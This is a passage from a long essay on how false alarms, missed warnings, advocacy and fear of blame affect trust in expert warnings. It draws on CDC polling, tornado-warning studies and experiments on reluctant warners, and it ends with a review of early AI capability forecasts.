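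Early 2020 does not fit that pattern. In March, after weeks of reassurances, roughly 85% of both Democrats and Republicans trusted the CDC at least a fair amount, according to the Washington Examiner's *RFK Jr. vaccine changes have hurt trust, with even some Republicans wary*. People often support officials more at the start of a crisis, which could have hidden any loss of trust caused by the reassurances. Pew Research Center (2026) found that the share of Americans with confidence in medical scientists rose slightly, from 87% in January 2019 to 89% in April 2020. It then dropped to 78% by December 2021 and was 79% in October 2025.

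Most of that drop came in 2021, after the first mask reversal and during disputes over vaccines, school closures and mandates. Surveys of the whole public cannot separate these causes. The Gretton experiment supports the idea that reversals did some harm, but a difference of 0.4 on a seven-point scale cannot be converted into a share of the population. Reversals also cannot easily explain the gap between the parties, since both received the same advice. By 2023, 88% of Democrats trusted the CDC for information about vaccines, compared with about 40% of Republicans.

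Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, became health secretary in February 2025, and that spring KFF, a health research organisation, found Republicans' trust rising and Democrats' falling. In January 2026 the government cut the number of diseases covered by routine childhood vaccination to 11, from 17 before October 2025. KFF (2026) found that only 55% of Democrats and 43% of Republicans trusted the CDC on vaccines. Among people who had heard about the new schedule, 53% said it made them trust federal health agencies less and 14% said more. Few of these surveys included a direct question about what changed people's trust, so this last result is the best evidence of a cause.

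The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Trust in CDC has fallen dramatically in the last year* (2026) describes an even sharper change. Trust in the CDC's health recommendations stayed around 75% from 2022 to 2025, then fell to 50% in 2026. The earlier level was well above the agency's Gallup rating, perhaps because people can follow an agency's advice without admiring its work. In a year, trust fell from 92% to 34% among Democrats and rose slightly among Republicans, from 63% to 67%, a change that no failed forecast explains. Trust in local health departments also fell, from 82% to 70%, even though Kennedy does not run them.

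Americans' loss of trust did not fully extend to scientists. In Pew Research Center's October 2025 survey, 90% of Democrats and 65% of Republicans had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists, about the same as a year earlier. Scientists can therefore keep the public's confidence while an agency that speaks for them loses it.

In Germany's annual Science Barometer, the share of people who trusted science and research rose from 46% in 2019 to 73% in April 2020. It fell to 60% by that November and was 55% in 2024, still higher than before the pandemic. German officials also reversed their advice on masks, so a reversal does not always leave trust below where it started.

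The American decline may also have causes unrelated to health. *The surprising truth about trust in science* attributes the recent fall in Americans' strong confidence in the scientific community to a wider loss of trust in civic institutions. AP's *Mistrust of US government information is rising across major issues* (2026) reports that most Americans now have little or no trust in federal information about elections, foreign affairs or the environment.

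## What audiences do after false alarms and missed warnings

Polls about the CDC cannot isolate the effect of one failed forecast. Weather warnings provide clearer evidence because forecasters issue thousands of them, most people learn within hours whether the storm came, and psychologists can stage false alarms in a laboratory. We can judge people's reactions better if we know how much trust they ought to lose.

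### What an audience should infer

Suppose Ann puts the chance of a flood at 10% and Ben puts it at 1%. A listener thinks they are equally likely to have the right number. No flood comes. Ann had given that outcome a 90% chance and Ben had given it 99%, so the odds on Ann against Ben should change by a factor of

0.90 ÷ 0.99 ≈ 0.91

The listener's confidence that Ann was right should fall from 50% to about 48%. If Ann had said 90%, the factor would have been 0.10 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.10, and the listener's confidence should have fallen to 9%.

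If a flood comes, the evidence favors a forecaster who said 10% over one who said 1% by ten to one, and it would take about 24 dry outcomes in a row to cancel that advantage. So when a harm is rare, a sensible listener loses little trust in a forecaster after a false alarm and much more after a miss, provided the person who warned gave a low probability.

A run of failed warnings should count against a forecaster more than a single failure does, but less than most people would think. If a forecaster correctly gives each of twenty independent events a 5% chance, there is about a 36% chance that none of them will happen (0.95²⁰). If the true chance of each event is only 1%, that rises to 82%. A listener who starts out thinking 5% and 1% equally likely to be right should therefore lower their confidence in the 5% forecaster from 50% to about 30% after twenty failures. If the warnings all depend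 on one shared assumption, they will tend to fail together, so the run is even weaker evidence.

The listener needs a number from Ann to do this calculation. If she said only that a flood was a danger, people have to guess what probability she meant, and anyone who took her to mean 90% will reasonably discount her warnings by a factor of ten.

### False alarms in the laboratory

Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn of the University of Washington tested how people respond to advice that is usually wrong (*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, 2015). The fullest account is in LeClerc's thesis, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014). Students played the manager of a road maintenance company for 60 winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000 a night in play money, and leaving them unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000. Under the cost-loss rule, they should have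 salted whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20%.

Most of them had a computer aid that recommended salting when the chance passed a threshold, which differed between groups. LeClerc analysed 354 students, after dropping 34 who had made wild temperature estimates or salted every night. Frost came on 18 of the 60 nights, and the aid performed like this:

| Threshold | Nights it advised salting | False alarms | Frosts it missed | Students' trust (1 to 6) | Compliance |
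|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 | 0 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 | 2 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 6 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 11 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

A compliance score of 1 means that students followed the advice no more often than people without it would have matched it by chance. Trust rose as false alarms became rarer, but most of the increase came at the first step. Students said they trusted the aid most at the 40% threshold, even though it had no influence on what they did, perhaps because it had missed 11 of the 18 frosts.

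Roulston and Smith proposed that forecasters raise their warning thresholds to keep people's trust. LeClerc found little support for this. Among students who saw only the advice, raising the threshold from 20% to 30% made no significant difference to trust, compliance or the quality of decisions.

Telling students the probability of frost worked better. At the 20% threshold, it cut the expected cost from about $1,050 to $991 a night. Perfect use of the forecasts would have cost $920, so giving the probabilities removed nearly half of the avoidable loss. Compliance rose from 1.11 to 1.20 and trust from 2.42 to 2.83, though the increase in trust fell just short of statistical significance.

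In an earlier round, where about 60% of the salting advice was a false alarm, students followed it for an average of three nights before giving up. LeClerc's attempt to explain the mathematics behind the advice to other students didn't help. People seem to want the forecast itself so that they can apply their own tolerance for risk, which is much what Jeffrey recommended in the 1950s.

The participants were students playing for small prizes, and every group had a false alarm ratio between 53% and 68%, so the experiment cannot show what would happen if the ratio fell from 90% to 10%. But the result about probabilities also appears in work on tornadoes. PreventionWeb's *The impact of probabilistic tornado warnings on risk perceptions and responses* describes two experiments that compared a plain warning area on a map with five versions that included probabilities. People who saw probabilities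 understood the danger better and trusted the warning more, although colour-coding confused some of them.

### Tornado warnings

About three quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, so tornadoes are a good test outside the laboratory. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared casualties from 1986 to 2004 across areas with different false alarm ratios. Other things being equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people where the ratio was higher. A rise of one standard deviation, a typical gap between areas, increased expected deaths by 12% to 29% and injuries by 14% to 32%.

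Earlier warnings also saved about as many lives. Simmons and Sutter concluded that the National Weather Service could not reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms to catch more tornadoes, or by doing the reverse.

Casualty counts do not measure how people respond to warnings. For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) telephoned 804 people within about a month of one of 17 events between 2008 and 2010 and asked how they had responded. People in counties with higher false alarm ratios were less likely to have done anything. The team estimated that a ratio ten percentage points higher cut the odds of taking some action by about 18% and the odds of taking shelter by about 39%.

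The people Trainor and colleagues interviewed had little idea how often local warnings were false alarms. Asked to rate the frequency of false alarms in their area from 1 to 10, 65% answered 1 or 2, although the true ratio in most areas was above 50%. A person's own rating did not predict whether they had acted. Neighbours and local habits may pass on the effect of false alarms without anyone counting them, or counties with many false alarms may differ in some other way, such as having weaker tornadoes. Trainor and colleagues urge caution about the result, and only 11% of the households they tried to reach took part.

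A larger study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), found no cry-wolf effect in a 2016 survey of 4,162 adults in the southeastern United States. The actual false alarm ratio for tornado warnings in a person's county did not predict whether they had taken protective action. People who thought false alarms were common were more likely, not less, to have acted. Taking action may have led them to think so, since people who take shelter for nothing are likely to remember it.

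Several differences could explain why these studies disagree. Lim and colleagues' county ratios were probably noisy. About 30% of their respondents lived in counties where every warning in five years had been false, which suggests that many counties had only a few warnings. A county with one warning can only score 0% or 100%, and such noise hides a modest effect. Trainor and colleagues also asked about a warning people had received a few weeks before, whereas the 2016 surveys asked about less recent events. Both teams agreed that people's impressions of the ratio have little to do with the real one, so measuring impressions is different from measuring the record.

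*False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) found that both false alarms and missed tornadoes lowered trust in the National Weather Service, and that people with less trust were less willing to respond to a future warning. But people were reporting what they would do, and LeClerc's students show that behaviour does not always match trust.

People may also judge a false alarm by its cause. When Trainor's team asked people what "false alarm" meant, 41% described a reasonable warning that didn't work out, such as a funnel cloud that never touched down. Another 35% described a warning issued without good reason, and some of them thought forecasters had lied. A few said there was no such thing as a false alarm with tornadoes.

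How often the alarm sounds probably matters as well. Any one place faces hurricanes far less often than tornado warnings, and LeClerc cites research in which most people who had evacuated unnecessarily for a hurricane said they would go again. In Carnation, a small town in Washington State, repeated false alarms had a much stronger effect. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* reports that the mayor drove to the evacuation site each time the alarm sounded and waited, but nobody came. One resident said that next time she would wait to find out whether the alarm was real.

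Together, the weather studies support a cry-wolf effect, but a weaker one than in Aesop's fable. For decades, three out of four warnings in the United States have been false alarms, and many Americans still take shelter.

### Is trust easier to lose than to gain?

In *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (1993), the psychologist Paul Slovic argued that trust builds slowly but "can be destroyed in an instant by a single mishap or mistake". He and his colleagues had asked people how each of 45 statements about the running of a nuclear power plant would change their trust in its managers. Eiser and White re-analysed the answers in *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost* (2006). They found that bad news lowered trust by an average of 4.73 points and good news raised it by 3.07, on a scale that ran to 7 in each direction.

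Slovic thought this was partly because bad news comes as definite events, such as accidents and lies, while good news is vague. For example, nobody can say how many positive events a day of safe operation contains. News organisations also give more attention to failures.

Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food and again found that bad news had a larger effect than good news. LeClerc found something similar in his salting experiment, where students who first received a stretch of poor forecasts did not regain their trust after the forecasts improved.

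But nuclear power was already unpopular, so bad news about it also confirmed what many people believed. In *New Information and Social Trust* (2002), Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues found in two surveys that people's existing trust in an industry affected how they responded to news about it. Eiser and White describe a direct test, in which people read the same six good and six bad events about either nuclear power or drug companies. Bad news had the larger effect for nuclear power, while good news did for drug companies, which people viewed more favourably.

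Eiser and his colleagues surveyed people living about 16 km from a British nuclear plant shortly before the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, then surveyed the same people afterwards. Opposition to nuclear power had grown only modestly, and people's earlier opinions still predicted their new ones well.

Slovic's list is also a poor guide to false alarms because much of the worst news on it concerned misconduct, such as falsified records and drunken staff. Eiser and White therefore described a study that separated hits, misses, false alarms and correct all-clears. People read about each outcome at a nuclear plant, in one version where the managers told the public and another where they didn't. In the false alarm that managers made public, they shut the plant down and warned local residents, and the cause turned out to be a faulty warning system.

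An openly admitted false alarm raised trust slightly more than an openly reported hit did. A concealed miss lowered trust the most. An openly admitted miss did much less damage, even though it involved a toxic leak. Averaged over all four outcomes, trust rose by 0.22 when the managers were open and fell by 0.80 when they weren't. Eiser and White say that the pattern also held for travel vaccinations, computer viruses and new drugs.

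This fits the calculation for Ann and Ben, in which a miss should do far more damage than a false alarm. It may also reflect how people judge motives. A manager who shuts down a plant unnecessarily loses money to protect other people, so the mistake is evidence that he cares about their safety. A scientist who gains fame or funding from a warning may not get the same credit.

In a related experiment, people trusted doctors in general a little less after reading that one doctor had wrongly called a situation safe. Scientists who advocate as a community should expect the same, because each member's mistakes harm the others. However, all these participants were reacting to one invented event, and Eiser and White acknowledge that several false alarms in a row might have a different effect.

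### Scientists who campaign, and scientists who admit doubt

Many scientists fear they will lose credibility if they urge action. In 2014, John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University tested whether this happens, in a study described in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust?* Each participant read the biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and one of his Facebook posts. Some posts reported a recent finding or discussed the risks of climate change, and others urged people to support a policy.

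In a study of 1,235 Americans, five of the six kinds of post by a climate scientist did not harm his credibility or that of his colleagues, according to PsyPost (2017). The exception was a post that supported building more nuclear power plants. Some readers may have objected more to the policy than to a scientist promoting one. In The Scientist's *The Science of Science Advocacy*, Kotcher said that climate scientists have "considerable latitude" to advocate in certain ways.

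The result is encouraging but narrow. Each person read one post by a man they had never heard of, no opponent accused him of exaggerating, and none of the posts supported a political party. The climate scientist Simon Donner, in a commentary quoted in *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017), welcomed the findings but warned scientists not to treat them as a "green light" to say anything without thinking about the consequences. Strangers on Facebook may be more forgiving than a scientist's own colleagues or employer.

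A survey of about 900 people in the United States and Germany, which one of its researchers described in Scientific American, found that most wanted climate scientists to be more politically engaged than they already were. *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (Cologna, Mede and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 71,922 people and found that most people in most countries trust scientists, and that respondents generally wanted scientists to take part in society and policymaking.

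The survey is good evidence that the world has not stopped trusting scientists, but weak evidence about the effects of warnings, because it measured trust in scientists as a whole, only once, and did not ask what had raised or lowered it. A small minority can decide an election in a closely divided country, and Cologna and colleagues note that distrust among such a minority may still affect whether governments use scientific evidence.

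Scientists have also worried that admitting uncertainty will make people trust them less. Experiments in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) suggest that this fear is mostly unfounded. According to AI Impacts' *Paper Summary*, people who saw a number with its uncertainty were less confident in the number, as they should have been, but trusted its source just as much. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar result for Covid-19 statistics from an international experiment with 10,519 people.

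Those participants saw a statistic and gave their opinion before anyone could find out whether the statistic was right. A range around a death count is also easier to accept than a 5% chance of disaster. LeClerc's experiments are more relevant to warnings, because his students saw the probability, made a choice and then learned what happened, 60 times. The 2021 forewarning experiment, in which a short message protected trust in officials who changed their advice, supports the same conclusion.

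### Harms that come once, or late

LeClerc's students could learn from experience how good their aid was, and people in tornado country can learn something about their forecasters. Nobody can learn this way about warnings of a harm that happens at most once. Such a harm has no false alarm ratio, so there is no equivalent of Simmons and Sutter's casualty figures or of the number of false alarms an audience will tolerate.

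When a community has no record of past warnings, listeners need another way to judge what it says. Eiser's work suggests that their existing opinion of the warner will strongly influence their judgment. They may also go by other groups' past warnings, as people do when they cite Y2K against climate scientists. Those warnings may be a poor guide, but a community with no record of its own can't easily offer a better one.

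Volcanoes are perhaps the closest natural comparison to AI risk, because a large eruption may come once in a lifetime. *Socio-economic value of data-driven event forecasts* (2026) contrasts the 1976–77 evacuation around La Soufrière, on the Caribbean island of Guadeloupe, with several failures to warn. No major eruption followed, but later reviewers judged the evacuation justified. The failures to warn at Nevado del Ruiz in Colombia in 1985, and more recently at Ontake in Japan and Whakaari in New Zealand, brought lasting criticism. Four famous cases are not a fair sample, and the evacuation caused a bitter dispute among French volcanologists at the time. Still, the pattern matches Eiser and White's experiment, in which misses did more damage than false alarms.

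Warnings about distant harms can also lose credibility before there is much evidence against them. Suppose Ann says there is a 10% chance of a disaster within 25 years, spread evenly over the period, and Ben says 1%. Ann's forecast implies a 98% chance that the first five years will be quiet, and Ben's implies 99.8%. Five quiet years should therefore multiply the odds that Ann is right rather than Ben by only about 0.98. Many listeners will have decided long before then that Ann was wrong, particularly if they remember the disaster but forget the 25-year period. A warning with no date is worse, since a hostile listener can call it a false alarm every year and the person who gave it can keep saying that the harm is still to come.

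Stating a probability and being open about mistakes are more likely to carry over, because people can respond to them without repeated experience. Eiser and White's participants reacted to a single event. But a false alarm that shuts a plant for a day is cheap, and an audience that has paid hundreds of billions of dollars for one may react less favorably. In the credibility model used earlier, these studies suggest that *m*, the loss from staying silent before a harm, is larger than *f*, the loss from a false alarm. When a false alarm is cheap and the warner explains it openly, *f* may even be negative.

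A community that stays silent loses trust only if the harm arrives and people learn what it knew, as they did when the tobacco companies' files came out.

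## Why individual experts hesitate to warn

If harm occurs without warning, people can blame the experts as a group, but they can rarely single out one scientist among the hundreds who kept quiet. A scientist who warns alone and turns out to be wrong is easy to identify. Silence is therefore less risky for an individual expert than for the field.

The credibility model for a community also works for one person. An expert who cares only about their own credibility will warn when p(h + m) > (1 − p)f, or

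p > f ÷ (f + h + m)

Here f is the credibility an expert loses by raising a false alarm, h is what they gain by warning correctly, and m is what they lose by staying silent if the harm comes. With the same made-up values as before (0.2, 0.3 and 0.3), this expert speaks up only when the chance of harm is above 25%. If nobody notices one person's silence, m is zero and the threshold rises to 40%. In that example, the cost-loss rule justified a warning at 1%. Most scientists also care about other people, so few would wait for 40%, but they still have a private incentive to wait too long.

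### Ten studies of reluctant warners

*Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) reports ten studies that looked for this reluctance in 5,342 participants. In one, 397 Americans imagined being experts on biological risk who saw a 5% chance that an extremely dangerous virus would emerge within three years. If it did, it would kill millions. The participants could recommend spending $10 billion on a vaccine that would prevent all the harm.

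Half the participants learned that the public would know who had warned, and the other half learned that they would stay anonymous. On a seven-point scale, average willingness to warn was 4.56 in the public group and 5.25 in the anonymous group. Average worry about blame was 4.12 in the public group and 2.90 in the anonymous group.

The warning was easy to justify. A 5% chance that the virus would kill even one million people is an expected loss of 50,000 lives, so the vaccine would cost $200,000 for each life saved. American regulators routinely accept costs of several million dollars to prevent one death.

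The researchers then tested whether people fear blame more when a warning will probably look wrong. They asked 539 Americans to imagine warning about a storm. Some were told that the storm had a 1% chance of happening and would cause 100 million deaths if it did. The others were told that it had a 99% chance and would cause one million. The expected deaths are almost the same, at 1 million and 990,000, but the warning would be a false alarm 99% of the time in the first case and 1% of the time in the second. Participants said how willing they would be to give up a quarter of a month's income to warn anonymously.

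Caviola and colleagues put similar choices to 498 elected local policymakers in the United States, who imagined writing a newspaper article about a threat to their town's revenue. The town had either a 1% chance of losing $100 million or a 99% chance of losing $1 million. They also asked 500 AI researchers, all authors of papers at leading machine learning conferences, to imagine warning about two AI risks that were equally important to prepare for. One was unlikely but severe, and the other was likely but milder. The average ratings were:

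| Participants | What they rated | Unlikely, severe risk | Likely, milder risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| American public | Willingness to pay for anonymity | 3.67 | 3.24 |
| American public | Fear of blame | 4.39 | 3.65 |
| Local policymakers | Preference for signing the article (1 to 5) | 3.87 | 4.14 |
| AI researchers | Worry about criticism | 3.56 | 2.96 |

Every group was more nervous about the unlikely risk. Another 381 people in China, who answered the storm questions in Mandarin, were more willing than the Americans to pay for anonymity, whichever storm they read about.

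The differences in the table are small, from about 0.3 to 0.7 points, and the policymakers leaned towards signing either article. The unlikely storm was also a hundred times deadlier than the likely one, so some people may have feared causing a panic more than being wrong. The participants only imagined warning anybody. Real experts have colleagues, funders and employers who could make the fear stronger, but they may also have spent years on the evidence and feel surer of it.

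Experts have some reason to fear blame for false alarms. Caviola and colleagues found that people thought a warning less justifiable if the harm did not follow, and that even judges and lawyers showed this outcome bias. Other experiments have found the bias much weaker when people compare both outcomes side by side, but the public sees only the outcome that occurred.

Experts may still overestimate how much they would be blamed for a false alarm. In four studies described in *Better safe than sorry*, many participants thought it was better to evacuate people from below a dam that then held than to correctly decide not to evacuate them. People may think less of a warning when no harm follows, but still prefer the official who gave it to one who did nothing. The participants did not have to leave home, though, and might have been less forgiving after a real evacuation.

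### Why unlikely risks are the hardest to report

An expert who wants to look accurate can have a reason to hide evidence of an unlikely danger. Suppose everyone thinks a disaster has a 5% chance. An expert then runs a test that gives the right answer 70% of the time, and it points to disaster. The chance is now

(0.05 × 0.7) ÷ (0.05 × 0.7 + 0.95 × 0.3) ≈ 11%

The danger has doubled to 11%, but a forecast of "no disaster" is still likely to be right. If the audience will judge the expert only on whether the forecast comes true, the expert does best to predict no disaster whatever the test showed, and nobody learns of the higher risk. Had everyone started at 50%, the same result would have raised the chance of disaster to 70%, and the expert would have gained by reporting it. *Looking into Crystal Balls* tested this kind of incentive in a laboratory experiment in which others rated participants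 on how well informed they seemed. Many participants misreported what they knew, but they misreported less when the outcome was more uncertain beforehand.

Caviola and colleagues found that people were also more reluctant to warn when they would be the only one warning, or when the risk was speculative. Price (2022), in *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, notes that catastrophic risks from new technology are usually novel, rare and hard to study, so scientists who raise them have to speculate, and their peers may disapprove of them as doomsayers and for holding unconventional views. An astronomer who points to an asteroid that anyone with a telescope can see faces little of this disapproval. Experts are therefore likely to be most reluctant to warn about dangers that few others have noticed, which is where a warning would add the most.

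Warning about one's own field may be harder still. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) discusses fears that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might create a black hole that destroyed the Earth. It argues that particle physicists with private doubts might have kept quiet to protect their careers. This argument about motives doesn't show that any physicist had such doubts, and the collider has since run for years without harm. Still, outsiders can't easily tell whether experts in a field agree or the doubters are afraid to speak.

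Employers can also attach financial penalties to criticism. When Daniel Kokotajlo left the AI company OpenAI in 2024, he risked losing valuable shares by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise it. AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, says the case influenced several bills. California's SB-53, signed in September 2025, includes whistleblower protections.

Laws like this don't address any embarrassment experts feel about giving warnings. *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* argues that people who work in AI policy should say what they really believe, because listeners are more likely to dismiss a fear when the speaker seems ashamed of it. The advice comes from one campaigner's experience, but it fits the worry about criticism that the 500 AI researchers reported.

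### How one warning leads to another

Caviola and colleagues found that people were much more likely to warn about an unlikely disaster if others already had, because they would not be the only ones to blame if nothing happened. They then simulated a group of experts who disagreed about how likely a risk was. The experts who thought it very likely, or who minded blame less, warned first. Each warning made it safer for the next most worried experts to speak, which led to a cascade of warnings.

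Small differences can decide whether a cascade starts. Suppose each of ten experts will warn only after a certain number of others have. The first needs nobody else, the second needs one other person, and so on up to nine. All ten end up warning. But if the second expert needs two others instead of one, the first expert speaks and nobody follows. The two groups have almost identical views, but the public hears from ten worried experts in one case and what looks like a lone alarmist in the other. The sociologist Mark Granovetter used a similar example in 1978 to explain why one crowd riots and another like it doesn't.

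A cascade can also spread a claim widely even when little information supports it. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) describes two ways this happens. People who know little about a risk may believe in it because others seem to, and each new believer makes it look more credible to the next person. Other people privately doubt the claim but go along with it to avoid disapproval.

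Suppose five experts each have independent evidence that doubles the odds that a danger is real. Their combined evidence should multiply the odds by 2⁵, or 32. If instead four of them signed a warning only because they trusted the fifth, the odds should just double, although the public sees five names either way.

Kuran and Sunstein's main example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls built beside more than 21,000 tons of buried chemical waste. Heavy rain made the canal overflow in 1976, and residents began to fear for their health. In 1980 a study reported chromosome damage in 11 of 36 residents, and somebody leaked it to the press before other scientists had reviewed it. A panel appointed by the state's governor endorsed none of the reports of serious illness, but President Carter still ordered the relocation of 700 more families, and that year Congress set aside $1.6 billion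 to clean up waste sites.

According to Kuran and Sunstein, anyone who questioned the data on Love Canal risked fierce criticism, so the fear of blame silenced the doubters. They add that the contamination was never shown to be a significant risk. But they relied partly on the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, a sceptic about environmental scares, and the state's later follow-up found signs of extra birth defects. Love Canal is therefore better evidence of how doubters fall silent than of a false alarm.

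Signatures can also mislead people about what the signatories believe. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risk, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed 143 early signatories and heard from 37. Almost none had much hope of a pause, and a large majority did not expect the apocalyptic scenarios in parts of the letter. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line", and another signatory had not read it all. They signed mainly to make developers, regulators and the public more cautious. The 37 may not be typical, but their signatures were much better evidence that they wanted AI companies to slow down than that they believed the letter's worst predictions.

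### What alarm can earn

A scientist can also gain attention, grants and status from warning too strongly, while the whole field shares any loss of trust.

Mixed evidence suggests that careful scientists may get less attention than careless campaigners. *Apocalypse now?* (Rode and Fischbeck, 2021) found that forecasts of climate catastrophe had a smaller online presence if they mentioned uncertainty. According to *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021), their university's summary of the work, 81% of scientists' forecasts mentioned uncertainty, compared with less than half of those by other people. But the forecasters who left it out included Prince Charles, whose fame would have drawn attention anyway.

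Studies of health research give less support to the idea that exaggeration wins news coverage. In *Association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, 59% of press releases with exaggerated advice led to news stories, compared with 52% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. In *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News*, the figures were 34% for press releases with exaggerated advice and 53% for the others. Exaggeration does seem to carry over from press releases to the news. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019) note in *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* that earlier research found exaggeration in the news mostly when the press release was also exaggerated. Scientists who exaggerate to get coverage may therefore mislead readers without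 getting more of it.

Promotional language may help applicants win research money. Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Use of Promotional Language in Grant Applications and Grant Success*, estimated that the odds of funding can be more than 50% higher for applications with the most promotional words than for those with the fewest. A 50% increase in the odds would raise a 20% chance of funding to about 27%. *Promotional language and the adoption of innovative ideas in science* also found more such words in funded applications. The link may arise partly because good projects give applicants more to promote. The promotional words praise the research, and neither study tested whether frightening claims win grants.

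Alarming results can bring status as well. Early experiments suggested that ocean acidification, caused by carbon dioxide dissolving in seawater, drastically changed how fish behave. *Meta-analysis reveals an extreme "decline effect" in the impacts of ocean acidification* (Clements, Sundin and colleagues, 2022) found that the average effect shrank from more than 5 in 2009–10 to less than 0.5 after 2015. Each effect is the logarithm of a ratio, so 5 means roughly a 150-fold difference between fish in acidified and ordinary seawater, and 0.5 a difference of about 65%. The studies with large effects tended to be small, but they appeared in prominent journals and attracted many citations.

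Philip Munday, who had worked on some of the early experiments, disputed this in *Reanalysis shows there is not an extreme decline effect* (2022). He attributed the finding to the way the team had handled zeros in the data, errors and missing studies. Clements, Sundin and colleagues replied in *Extreme original data yield extreme decline effects* (2023) that the decline was still one of the strongest in ecology after his changes, and that papers by particular authors were the main cause. If so, the case is evidence about a few researchers and the journals that published them more than about the whole field.

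Scientists can make a risk sound worse without stating anything false. Galiani, Mettola La Giglia and Sosa (2026), in *Divergence in Climate Change Communication*, used language models to compare about 114,000 pairs of matching claims from IPCC reports and ten American and British news outlets. The IPCC's summaries leaned towards the severe end of the underlying reports, and the outlets' coverage leaned further, but both stayed within the scientific ranges. Summaries can lean towards the severe end even if cautious group discussion has made the ranges themselves too low.

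### Safer ways to warn

An expert who warns about an unlikely risk can reduce the blame for a false alarm by saying that the risk is unlikely. Caviola and colleagues found that when a harm did not occur, people trusted the warner more and blamed them less if they had stated its likelihood. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, compared forecasters who used words to call an event improbable with those who used numbers. Those who used numbers kept more credibility if the event happened, but less if it didn't. Since rare harms usually don't occur, "unlikely" might protect the warner better than "5%". But listeners need the number to decide what to do, and the experiment also found that numbers conveyed the probability more clearly.

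Caviola and colleagues also propose anonymous warning systems. An institution would publish an expert's estimate, arguments and evidence, and describe their expertise, but withhold their name. Experts would avoid blame but also gain no recognition, so the system should attract fewer people who want attention. In a small field, however, colleagues might guess who had written the warning. The virus study also avoided the hardest problem by assuring participants that decision makers would take even an anonymous warning seriously.

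Real decision makers might not believe an expert's warning. Colo and Pommey (2026), in *Communication Failure*, model an expert who wants the best for everyone but cannot prove what they know. They argue that this may help explain why years of climate reports have caused too little concern. A factory owner who would have to pay to cut pollution, mainly for other people's benefit, has reason to suspect such an expert of exaggerating. If the warning is anonymous, the owner also cannot check how the expert's past forecasts turned out.

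Institutions might do better to ask experts regularly to list every risk they see, including speculative ones, and to estimate and recommend responses to each. An expert who answers a question looks less like an alarmist than one who volunteers a warning. If everyone answers before seeing the others' replies, earlier replies can't sway later ones, and repeated answers about smaller risks build a record that people can check. In 1976, vaccine advisers privately put the chance of a swine flu pandemic at 2% to 20% but never gave a number at their meeting. Routine questions would have required them to write one down.

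None of the ten studies tested this proposal. Its most likely weakness is that officials would receive long lists of small risks every year and stop reading them.

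## AI risk warnings so far and how they have fared

In December 2024 the journalist Kevin Roose told a conference that AI safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem". People were starting to discount their predictions, he said, "because systems keep being released and keep not ending the world". Whether that is fair depends on what the advocates had claimed. AI safety researchers study how advanced AI could do serious harm and how to prevent it. They and their allies have made at least four kinds of public claim, and each needs a different test:

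| Kind of claim | Example | What can test it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability forecast | AI will win a maths medal by 2025 | The date arrives |
| Misuse warning | Criminals could use this model to break into computers | Tests of the model, and records of misuse |
| Policy threshold | Regulators should audit every model above a certain size | Only the evidence available at the time, because it predicts nothing |
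| Extinction estimate | AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone within ten years | Very little until the ten years are up |

### Forecasts of what AI would be able to do

Some forecasts were premature. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than they could within five years, or perhaps ten. In 2025 American hospitals offered a record number of radiology training places.

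When forecasters have put numbers on general progress, though, they have more often guessed too low. In August 2021 the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of the best scores that AI would reach on four tests. His *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022) compared the predictions for June 2022 with the results:

| Test | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Competition maths problems | 13% | 50% |
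| Exam questions in 57 subjects | 57% | 68% |
| Recognising actions in videos | 73% | 75% |
| Recognising images altered to fool the system | 70% | 67% |

The forecasters expected that AI would not solve half of the maths problems until 2025. They overestimated only one score, for resisting deliberate trickery, which is closer to a measure of safety than of ability.

In 2022, AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on earlier questions, took part in a Forecasting Research Institute tournament on catastrophic risks. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. Models from two companies reached it in July 2025. That result alone would not show that the forecasts were wrong, but both groups also underestimated progress on three other AI tests. Across all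 four, the superforecasters had given an average probability of about 10% to progress as fast as actually occurred, and the experts about 25%.

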